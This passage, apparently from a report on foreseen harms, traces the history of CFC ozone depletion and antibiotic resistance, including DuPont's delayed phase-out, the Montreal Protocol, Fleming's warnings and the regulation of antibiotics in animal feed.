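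Neither side foresaw the most widespread injury, a small loss of intelligence in children. The critics expected illness that a trained doctor could diagnose, such as anaemia, colic and kidney disease. Emerson came closest when he told the conference that serious lead poisoning seemed to leave people with less capacity for "work and attention and self-control", and that health officers had to look for "something a little less than good health", but he too was talking about workers. Doctors in Australia and the United States had already published cases of children poisoned by lead paint, yet the speakers on public health in Washington talked about garage hands, drivers and traffic policemen. A loss of two or three IQ points can't be noticed in any one child, and in 1925 nobody had the blood tests or large surveys that could have shown it in a whole population.

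## CFCs: a prediction made in 1974 and acted on in stages

Thomas Midgley, whose team found that lead stops engine knock, also led the General Motors chemists who developed the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants in the late 1920s. He had plenty of warning about lead, but there is no record of anyone predicting damage to the ozone layer when CFCs came on the market around 1930. Popular accounts often pair the two inventions as if he had ignored a known danger both times. Refrigerators at that time ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, so a leak could poison the household. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so they were safer. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) point out in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that until about 1970 nobody suspected that any manufactured chemical could destroy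 the ozone layer.

The warning about CFCs came in 1974, after four decades of use but before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Some countries then gave up CFC spray cans, but manufacturers kept making the gases for other uses, and the largest manufacturer did not agree to stop until March 1988. Those fourteen years are the period of knowing acceptance that needs explaining.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

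Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 35 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, also wanted to know where the gases went, and in 1972 it invited the other makers to a meeting. It noted that almost a billion pounds of CFCs escaped each year and that it would be "prudent" to investigate any effects on plants and animals.

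Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, looked for whatever would eventually break the gases down. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them, and rain does not wash them out.
2. Over many years, air currents carry them up into the stratosphere.
3. High in the stratosphere, where there is less ozone overhead to block it, strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine atoms.
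4. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom and is free to attack again.

The last step consists of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs turns an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst and comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. This is how a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air could thin the whole ozone layer.

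Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that their concentration would reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, give lifetimes within that range for the two most widely used types, 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. At a press conference, Molina and Rowland also warned that even a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Scientists did not expect to notice any loss until the middle of the twenty-first century.

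In 1975, the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan gave a second warning, showing that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate about 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. His paper attracted less attention than Molina and Rowland's, and the argument about CFCs over the next decade was almost entirely about ozone.

### Spray cans and refrigerators

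Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. These made up about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, and they were the easiest uses to give up because other propellants were cheaper.

American shoppers and companies acted before the federal government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and several competitors followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York State required warning labels. By the time three federal agencies banned all non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had switched. Canada and Sweden also passed bans, but most of Europe did not. According to Andersen and colleagues, European aerosol makers denied that alternatives were available, even though the products they sold in the United States no longer contained CFCs.

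Manufacturers still used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and as solvents to clean electronic circuits. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the controls to these uses and eventually to ban the chemicals. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. DuPont and other companies formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan, which had little support anyway. The public had lost interest once the spray cans had gone, and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules. The Academy then cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent in reports published in 1982 and 1983.

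That revision makes it harder to blame the officials who waited. Anyone who followed the science closely in 1983 had good reason to think the danger was much smaller than it had looked three years earlier. But it was still not negligible. Experts later in the decade used a rule of thumb that each 1 per cent loss of ozone could raise skin cancer rates by 5 to 7 per cent. By that rule, even the low estimate implied an increase of at least 10 per cent.

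Flat output was a weaker argument for waiting, because the amount of gas in the air can rise even when output does not. DuPont said in a position statement of September 1986 that it had opposed further rules partly because world output had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. However, a gas that lasts about a hundred years loses only roughly 1 per cent of its total each year. If the atmosphere holds fifteen years' worth of emissions, the amount that breaks down each year equals about 15 per cent of a year's emissions, and the other 85 per cent adds to the total. EPA officials gave the same figure in 1986, saying that production would have to fall by 85 per cent immediately to stop chlorine from building up. The aerosol bans had only slowed the build-up, and by the mid-1980s the growth of refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had cancelled out their effect.

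### DuPont's promise

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 its officials promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", according to a report of the time quoted in *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). A company advertisement that year set the condition as "reputable evidence". Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925. Under both promises, the product stayed on sale while others looked for proof, and the company judged when the proof was good enough.

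Russell Peterson, President Ford's chief environmental adviser and a DuPont chemist for twenty-six years before that, rejected this burden of proof. "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty," he said in September 1976, calling for immediate regulation.

DuPont and other manufacturers put several million dollars into academic research on the theory while asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A company spokesman said industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Other opponents attacked Molina and Rowland personally, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two were KGB agents.

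DuPont also looked for substitutes, and by the late 1970s its chemists had identified several, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. When the threat of regulation receded in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". He was right about the market, because the damage to the ozone layer was spread over everyone on Earth and no refrigerator buyer had a reason to pay extra to avoid it.

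In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, used the latest models to calculate what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario led to a significant loss of ozone. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on emissions. It still maintained that there was no immediate hazard, but said substitutes could be on sale in large volumes in about five years if there were incentives.

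A year later, on 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont supported the treaty, though its officials would have preferred 20 or 30 years to make the change.

Three American senators then wrote to DuPont to remind it of its old promise. In early March 1988 Heckert refused to stop production, saying that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. According to the Los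 Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company's own analysis showed that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even under the treaty.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it followed the science, and Heckert claimed that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". The dates support him for March 1988, when DuPont made its announcement only nine days after the panel's report. The panel had also measured ozone loss, which earlier studies had only forecast. In part of the northern hemisphere, the loss was already about as large as the eventual loss the Academy had predicted in the early 1980s.

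But new measurements cannot explain why DuPont began to support limits in 1986. The company wrote in its statement that year that measurements had shown no persistent change in total global ozone over twenty years. Scientists also had not settled the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the treaty. The strongest evidence became public shortly afterwards, from research aircraft that found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) inside the hole.

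Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to make more money from the substitutes than from CFCs. The end of CFC aerosols had left American factories with too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would accept the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would have no reason to switch while cheap CFCs were available. The new market therefore depended on governments restricting CFCs.

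This explains why a manufacturer would welcome regulation of its own product, but it explains the timing less well. DuPont had known about the substitutes since the late 1970s and had abandoned them. Its European competitors had similar long-term interests and still resisted regulation. The profits were also far from certain. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new solvent, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress later taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

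The threat of American regulation is much of the missing explanation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on its 1980 proposal, and the settlement committed the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate. After the discovery of the ozone hole, Steed and the director of the industry's lobby group both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had already seen American producers lose an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban while European firms carried on selling, and a treaty would at least bind those firms too.

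The political scientist Peter Haas put more weight on scientists and the officials who shared their views. In a 1992 article he described a network of them in the EPA, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme who agreed on the danger early and pressed for deep cuts before the proof was complete. His account helps explain why the United States pushed for a strong treaty while Britain and France, where the network was weaker, stayed closer to their manufacturers. It also partly applies to DuPont, because Steed and McFarland used models from an international scientific assessment, and McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel.

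DuPont probably made its 1986 decision mainly because it expected regulation and had something else to sell. The 1988 measurements then determined when it gave up CFCs altogether, partly by convincing its scientists and partly by making stricter laws almost certain. General concern for the environment explains less, since in 1984 the company had decided to keep using PFOA, a chemical it knew was getting into drinking water near one of its plants.

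DuPont had spent years emphasising the uncertainties in the science, but once it had committed itself to the substitutes, its executives urged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the phase-out. Governments meeting in London in June 1990 had already agreed to end CFC production by 2000, with a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The United States brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

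### How accurate the prediction was

Molina and Rowland were right about the cause of ozone depletion. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made ozone-depleting substances as the primary cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had shown that nitrogen oxides could also destroy ozone.

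Molina and Rowland did not foresee where the worst ozone loss would occur or how soon. They expected a gradual thinning, but instruments in Antarctica recorded a fall of about 20 per cent as early as 1981. The 1974 theory dealt only with reactions between gases. In most of the stratosphere, much of the chlorine is held in compounds that do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles turn those compounds into forms that release chlorine atoms when sunlight returns in spring. The prediction was therefore too low, and so were the lower estimates that had reassured people in the early 1980s.

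Nobody can check the forecasts of eventual worldwide loss, because they assumed that emissions would continue. This is the last item on Merton's list, a public prediction that changes what people do and so does not come true. Computer models offer a partial test. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The EPA has estimated that in the United States the treaty will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million deaths from the disease and more than 45 million cases of cataracts. These figures extend to 2165 and depend heavily on the assumption that nobody would have acted later, even as the damage became obvious.

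Willi and colleagues estimated the cost of the delay. They modelled what would have happened if the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, at the pace it later achieved under the treaty:

| Measure | Effect of starting in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Peak ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, middle latitudes | about 20% lower |
| Peak ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, polar regions | about 30% lower |
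| Return to 1980 levels, middle latitudes | about 20 years earlier |
| End of the Antarctic ozone hole | about 25 years earlier |
| Greenhouse gas emissions avoided, 1975–2000 | equal to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |

The ozone hole would have appeared anyway, because factories had already released too many CFCs by 1974, but it would have been smaller and shallower. The last row equals about 16 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions over the same years. The scenario somewhat overstates what was possible in 1975, because it relies partly on recycling equipment and cleaning methods that companies developed only when the treaty gave them a reason to. McFarland, the former DuPont scientist, co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues show that waiting did harm even though the treaty eventually succeeded, but they do not call the actual course unreasonable, given how uncertain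 the science was.

### The recovery so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Some of the replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do almost no damage to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them too.

The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than production fell, because CFCs last so long. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of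 Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that recovery could be delayed by up to a decade. The causes include debris from spacecraft and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories are still allowed to use as raw materials for other products.

The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually powerful polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million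 square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

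## Antibiotic resistance: a harm predicted by penicillin's discoverer

The first hint that penicillin might fail came in December 1940, when two Oxford scientists reported that some bacteria could destroy it. Doctors had not yet treated a seriously ill patient with the drug. Five years later Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned that careless use would breed infections it could not cure. Doctors went on prescribing it, and few people would say that they should have stopped. But farmers also began feeding antibiotics to healthy pigs and chickens to make them grow faster, and accepting resistance for that purpose is much harder to justify.

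### How antibiotics select for resistance

An antibiotic kills bacteria or stops them from multiplying. A resistant bacterium survives a dose that would normally work, often because it has a gene for an enzyme that breaks the drug down. In a large population, a few bacteria may carry such a gene before treatment begins. The drug then helps them by killing their competitors.

Suppose a million bacteria live in someone's gut and ten of them are resistant. A course of antibiotics kills 99.99 per cent of the others and none of the ten. The survivors all multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, and the patient later takes a second course.

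| Stage | Susceptible | Resistant | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After the first course | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After regrowth | 909,091 | 90,909 | 9% |
| After the second course | 91 | 90,909 | 99.9% |

The first course raises the resistant share about 9,000 times, even though it looks like a complete success because only 110 bacteria are left. In a real infection, the immune system usually kills the few survivors, which is why antibiotics cure people. When no drug is present, resistant bacteria often grow a little more slowly than others, so their share can fall again after treatment stops.

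Bacteria pass on resistance in two ways. A dividing cell passes its genes to its descendants (vertical spread). A cell can also give a nearby cell, sometimes of another species, a copy of a small loop of DNA called a plasmid (horizontal spread). One plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs. Most experts of the 1950s considered only vertical spread, which made using antibiotics on farms look much safer than it was.

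### The early warnings

Scientists knew about drug resistance well before penicillin. Between 1907 and 1909 the German bacteriologist Paul Ehrlich found that the parasites behind sleeping sickness became resistant after repeated weak doses of arsenic compounds. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) also describes resistance to the sulphonamides, synthetic drugs that came into use in the 1930s. In 1937 doctors in Baltimore saw cases of gonorrhoea that resisted these drugs. By 1944 the treatment was failing more than 30 per cent of the time, and by the end of the decade over 90 per cent of laboratory samples were resistant. The doctors who reported the problem had wanted the drugs to be available only on prescription.

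Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain belonged to the Oxford team that turned Fleming's mould into a medicine. On 28 December 1940 they reported in *An Enzyme from Bacteria able to Destroy Penicillin* (Abraham and Chain, 1940) that penicillin mixed with an extract of the gut bacterium *E. coli* lost all its power to stop bacteria growing after three hours at body temperature. A solution without the extract kept its full strength. Penicillin had never worked well against *E. coli*, so the experiment showed that bacteria could have a defence against the drug, but not that the bacteria behind the infections doctors hoped to cure would acquire one. The team treated its first seriously ill patient about six weeks after the report.

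In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon in Boston found penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections, in hospital patients. They also produced resistance in the laboratory by exposing successive generations of the bacteria to weak solutions of the drug. *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* (Chambers, 2001) estimates that a quarter of hospital strains were resistant within about six years of penicillin's introduction in 1941.

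Fleming's warnings therefore came after the first cases. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) scored his warning highly for foresight but wrongly dates the first documented resistance to more than twenty years after it. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* traces an early version of the warning to the *New York Times* of 26 June 1945, where Fleming blamed "the thoughtless person playing with penicillin" for the later death of someone with a resistant infection. He repeated the warning that December in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), saying that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory with doses too weak to kill them, and that "the same thing has occasionally happened in the body".

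Fleming feared what would happen once anyone could buy penicillin in the shops. In his example, a Mr X has a sore throat and takes too little penicillin to kill the streptococci. They become resistant, and he passes them on to his wife. She gets pneumonia, penicillin fails and she dies. "If you use penicillin, use enough," Fleming concluded.

### What Fleming got wrong

Fleming was right that exposure to penicillin breeds resistant bacteria, which can then kill someone who never misused the drug. But Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, point out that the scenario he described fits only a narrow set of infections, which doesn't include streptococcal sore throat. The streptococcus that usually causes it is still not resistant to penicillin.

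Jamrozik and Heriot attribute the vast majority of the resistance that comes from treating people to "bystander selection". An antibiotic reaches the whole body, including the harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin. Resistant bacteria survive and multiply in the space the others leave, and they may later cause an infection or pass their genes to more dangerous bacteria. This happens even when the patient follows the instructions. Longer courses and drugs that attack more kinds of bacteria make the problem worse, so Fleming's advice to use plenty can be unhelpful.

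Fleming did not say how large the problem would become. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, supplied the first good figures. She found very few resistant staphylococci from before 1944. The share of staphylococci that were resistant rose from 12.5 to 38 per cent between April 1946 and June 1947, and in 1948 she reported 59 per cent. A few resistant strains were spreading from patient to patient, partly through nurses who carried them in their noses. She wrote that indiscriminate use of penicillin, especially to prevent infections, was "seriously menacing" its future reputation. Barber's 1948 evidence is stronger than Fleming's lecture under the test that an early warning must get the size of the harm roughly right.

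### Treating the sick

In 1947 Parliament made penicillin available only on prescription, partly because of fears of the resistance that Fleming had described, according to *Swann Song*, a history of antibiotics on British farms (Kirchhelle, 2018). Doctors could still prescribe it as they saw fit, and resistance kept spreading. Among the blood samples with *S. aureus* that a Danish laboratory received between 1957 and 1966, the bacteria were resistant to penicillin in 85 to 90 per cent of those from hospital infections and 65 to 70 per cent of those from infections caught elsewhere.

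Doctors discussed this openly. A medical journal's *Editorial* (1958) described the drug-resistant organism as the drawback of being able to treat infections with antibiotics. The drawback was worth accepting, because unused antibiotics would stay effective but save no lives. Chambers considers resistance unavoidable if these drugs are used, and thinks the only question is how common it will become.

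But the argument applies only to treatment that helps somebody. Jamrozik and Heriot report that almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals do the patient no good. Doctors write them because they are unsure of the diagnosis or afraid that colleagues will criticise them for doing too little, and because resistance in the wider community seems remote.

Some people tried early to cut this waste. Barber's later measures at Hammersmith brought resistant staphylococci in the hospital under control. Karl Evang, Norway's director of health, restricted certain antibiotics in the late 1940s and drew harsh public criticism, according to *Less Is More*, a history of Norwegian drug policy. He complained that overuse had quickly "dulled the new sword put in our hands". The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on resistance in 1959, but the experts could not agree on a definition,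 and the WHO did not take on tracking resistance internationally.

### Penicillin for pigs

In 1949 Thomas Jukes and Robert Stokstad, at the American drug maker Lederle, were looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12 for chicken feed. They tried the waste from making the antibiotic Aureomycin, a tetracycline. The chickens grew much faster than expected, and the researchers traced the effect to small amounts of antibiotic left in the mash, according to *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry*. In 1951 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed farmers to put antibiotics in feed without a prescription. *Multi-Detection of Veterinary Medicines in Animal Feed for Production* reports that studies in the 1970s found weight gains of about 11 per cent with penicillin and 8 to 10 per cent with tetracyclines.

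Britain followed in 1953, when it was short of foreign currency and nearing the end of meat rationing. Officials hoped to produce more meat from less imported feed. Kirchhelle found that officials were keener than farmers, and that Britain's own feeding trials had been disappointing. A health ministry official objected that the 1947 law existed to prevent indiscriminate use and the "danger of producing penicillin resistant strains of pathogens". In Parliament, a Conservative member asked whether the country had "all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". The agriculture minister privately told the head of the farmers' union that he considered the change a medical experiment.

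The warning had reached the decision-makers, but most of their advisers sincerely thought the risk was negligible. They believed that resistance passed only from parent to offspring, so any problem would stay on the farm and fade once the farmer stopped using the drug. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, added that vets and doctors could switch to other antibiotics if penicillin failed. That was a reasonable hope when companies were introducing new classes of antibiotics every few years. But Britain had no system for monitoring resistance on farms, and allowing antibiotics in feed without one was less reasonable. Sales of feed with antibiotics rose from about 69,000 tons in 1954 to 446,000 tons in 1959.

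The vet Herbert Williams Smith made some of the missing measurements himself. He found tetracycline-resistant *S. aureus* in 67 per cent of 160 pigs on tetracycline feed and in 14 per cent of 50 people who looked after chickens on medicated feed. He compared the bacteria using viruses that infect only particular strains, and found that the resistant strains in people and animals were largely the same.

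In 1960 he presented evidence of this kind to an official committee under Lord Netherthorpe, a former president of the farmers' union. Braude, who sat on its scientific subcommittee, asked for conclusive proof that resistant bacteria from farms had harmed anyone, which Williams Smith did not have. Another member, the bacteriologist James Howie, offered the subcommittee a choice between banning antibiotics in feed, permitting them generally and leaving the rules as they were. The existing rules looked like a moderate compromise between the other two options. In 1962 the committee kept them and recommended extending them to calves, although it also wanted to reserve new antibiotics for medicine if they were useful there.

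### The Swann report

Evidence from 1965 made it much harder to believe that resistance would stay on the farm. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, was tracking a strain of salmonella called type 29. In the six months to April 1962 his laboratory received nine samples of it, none of them resistant. In the same months of 1964–65 it received 800, of which 784 were resistant and 151 came from people. Investigators traced most of the outbreaks to a calf dealer in Sussex. He sold very young calves with six-week feeding kits that contained many of the antibiotics type 29 could resist, and no law allowed officials to stop him.

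Anderson and his colleague Naomi Datta showed that bacteria of this kind could pass resistance to each other on plasmids. Because a plasmid may carry several resistance genes, feeding animals one drug could also preserve resistance to others. Anderson told the Netherthorpe subcommittee that nobody knew whether resistance would die out after farmers stopped using the drugs, and that the subcommittee should act before the change became irreversible. It asked for more research. Its second report, finished in January 1967, called for a review of antibiotics in veterinary medicine, but the Agricultural Research Council blocked publication because it thought the report unfair to vets.

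Later that year fifteen babies in Middlesbrough died of gastroenteritis from resistant *E. coli*, and a BBC programme linked the deaths to antibiotics on farms. Thirty more babies died in Manchester over the winter of 1968–69. Anderson himself said the Middlesbrough strains might have come from people or from animals. Like the deaths of the Bayway lead workers, these deaths got the public's attention without settling the experts' dispute. Kirchhelle concludes in *Pyrrhic Progress* (2015), from the British and American record, that effective regulation of antibiotics came only after sustained reform or a large crisis.

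The government appointed a new committee under the biologist Michael Swann, which reported in November 1969. It could not say how large the danger was, but it refused to let the "cry for more research" delay action. It recommended that farmers use an antibiotic to promote growth only if the drug was worth the money, had little or no use in treatment and did not make other treatments less effective. Penicillin and the tetracyclines did not meet these conditions, and Britain banned them as growth promoters in 1971. The European Economic Community adopted similar rules.

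The Swann report is a rare case of a government restricting a profitable practice before it had proof of harm, but the restrictions had two large gaps. Vets could still prescribe higher doses of the same drugs to healthy herds, and they earned a 50 per cent markup when they did. The committee found little excuse "in logic or theory" for this preventive use, yet left it to the vets' judgement. It estimated that British animals received 168 tons of antibiotics in 1967. In 2016, after several years of reductions, they still received 337 tons.

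Farmers could also switch to growth promoters that doctors did not use, but these affected medicine more than the committee had hoped. One of them, avoparcin, is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals reserve for dangerous infections. *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* describes how avoparcin in poultry feed bred gut bacteria called enterococci that also resisted vancomycin. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997, four more growth promoters in 1998 and the rest from 2006.

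### Levy's chickens and the American delay

The best-known test of whether antibiotics in animal feed spread resistance to people took place on a small farm near Boston in the mid-1970s. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts University, divided chickens into groups of 50 and gave some groups feed with a low dose of oxytetracycline. He then collected weekly samples from the chickens, from 11 people on the farm and from 24 neighbours.

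Within about a week, nearly all the gut bacteria in the treated chickens were resistant to tetracycline. The change in people was slower. After five to six months, more than 80 per cent of the bacteria were resistant in 31.3 per cent of samples from people on the farm, compared with 6.8 per cent of samples from neighbours, according to APUA's *Landmark papers on the consequences of antibiotic use in farm animals*. The bacteria also resisted drugs that had not been in the feed, as Anderson had predicted. Six months after Levy removed the antibiotic, most of the people no longer carried the resistant bacteria, according to *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock*.

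Levy studied only one farm and measured bacteria rather than illness. But his study was an experiment, in which resistance appeared in people after the drug was added to the feed and receded after it was removed. He published the results in 1976 and called for a re-evaluation of medicated feed.

The FDA had already reached a similar view, and in 1977 it proposed to withdraw its approval for low doses of penicillin in feed and for most low-dose uses of tetracyclines in feed. Farm and drug companies objected, and members of Congress who controlled the agency's budget told it to wait for further research. The National Academy of Sciences reported in 1980 that the existing data had neither proved nor disproved a danger to human health. At around that time, about 40 per cent of the antibiotics made in the United States were going into feed. Congressional committees repeated the instruction to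 wait, and the FDA left the proposal pending until 2011, when it formally dropped most of it.

The American case is a clearer example of knowing acceptance than Britain's 1953 decision, because by 1977 scientists understood horizontal spread and the responsible agency had decided that the practice should end. Congress could fairly say that nobody had counted the victims, but the proof it wanted may have been impossible to get. In 1995 the office that advised Congress on technology wrote, in *Antibiotics in Animal Husbandry*, that there was "no doubt that risk exists" and that direct evidence of illness was sparse. It also thought it was probably impossible to work out how many of the 40,000 salmonella cases reported each year were due to farm antibiotics. By the time someone falls ill, the bacterium may have passed through an abattoir, a kitchen and several other people.

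In 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop marketing antibiotics important in human medicine as growth promoters. They agreed, and since January 2017 American farmers have needed a vet's authorisation to put these drugs in feed or water. Sales of the drugs for livestock fell by a third between 2016 and 2017. As in Britain after Swann, vets could still authorise them to prevent disease in healthy animals.

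### What the livestock bans achieved

Farmers lost less than many had feared. Sweden was the first country to ban all growth promoters, in 1986, when nearly all its pig and broiler feed contained them. According to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*, the Swedish farmers' federation had itself asked for the ban. Some animals fell ill at first, and farmers dealt with this by improving hygiene and management. Denmark stopped using growth promoters in the 1990s, and *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics* cites a 2002 WHO report that found only a small effect on pig production and no harm to poultry production. According to *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production*, the European ban did not cause a large fall in output either, and the growth benefit is small or negligible on well-run modern farms. However, Danish and Dutch farmers gave sick animals more antibiotics afterwards,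 which offset part of the reduction in antibiotic use.

Denmark also measured resistance after it banned avoparcin in 1995. That year, about 73 per cent of one common type of enterococcus in its broilers was resistant to drugs of the vancomycin family. By 2000 the figure was about 6 per cent. In pigs the share stayed near 20 per cent for several years, because the resistance gene was linked to another that protected the bacteria against tylosin, which pig farmers were still using. It fell to 6 per cent after they cut back on tylosin. The Danish results support both sides of the old British argument, since resistance fell when farmers stopped using a drug, but not while they kept using another drug heavily that sustained it.

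The benefit to people is less certain. A 2017 review for WHO pooled studies of such restrictions and found that the share of resistant bacteria in animals was typically about 15 percentage points lower. Fewer studies looked at people, mostly farm workers, but they also suggested a reduction. Nobody has shown how many deaths the bans prevented.

### A shared resource and fewer new drugs

The effectiveness of an antibiotic is a shared resource, like fish in the open sea. Each user gets the whole benefit of using the drug but bears only a small part of the resistance it causes. A pig farmer who gives up medicated feed loses the extra growth, while resistance in the country hardly changes because everyone else keeps using antibiotics. A ban that applies to all farmers removes this disadvantage, which may be one reason the Swedish federation could support one.

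Jamrozik and Heriot think the comparison is a poor fit for medicine. A fisherman gains from every extra fish, but a patient gains nothing from unnecessary antibiotics and runs the greatest risk of a resistant infection afterwards. Hospitals can also slow the spread of resistance with better hygiene, regardless of how much doctors prescribe. These objections are weaker for farms, where farmers sell fatter animals and much of the harm falls on strangers who become ill.

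Braude's answer to resistance, that there would always be another antibiotic, worked for about a decade. Companies introduced more than twenty classes of antibiotics between the 1940s and 1962, but no new class reached the market between 1962 and 2000, according to *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics*. This was partly because researchers had already discovered the classes that were easiest to find.

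Resistance also makes new antibiotics a poor investment. A company normally recovers the cost of developing a drug by selling as much of it as possible while the patent lasts. But doctors want to save a new antibiotic for patients whom nothing else can cure, because bacteria would become resistant sooner if it were used freely. Those patients take it for only a week or two. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Since 2022 the health service in England has tried paying a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, regardless of how many patients receive them, so that the maker has no reason to push sales. Orsini and colleagues count 13 new antibiotics since 2017 for treating the most important bacteria, which are already becoming less susceptible to some of these drugs.

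### The number of deaths

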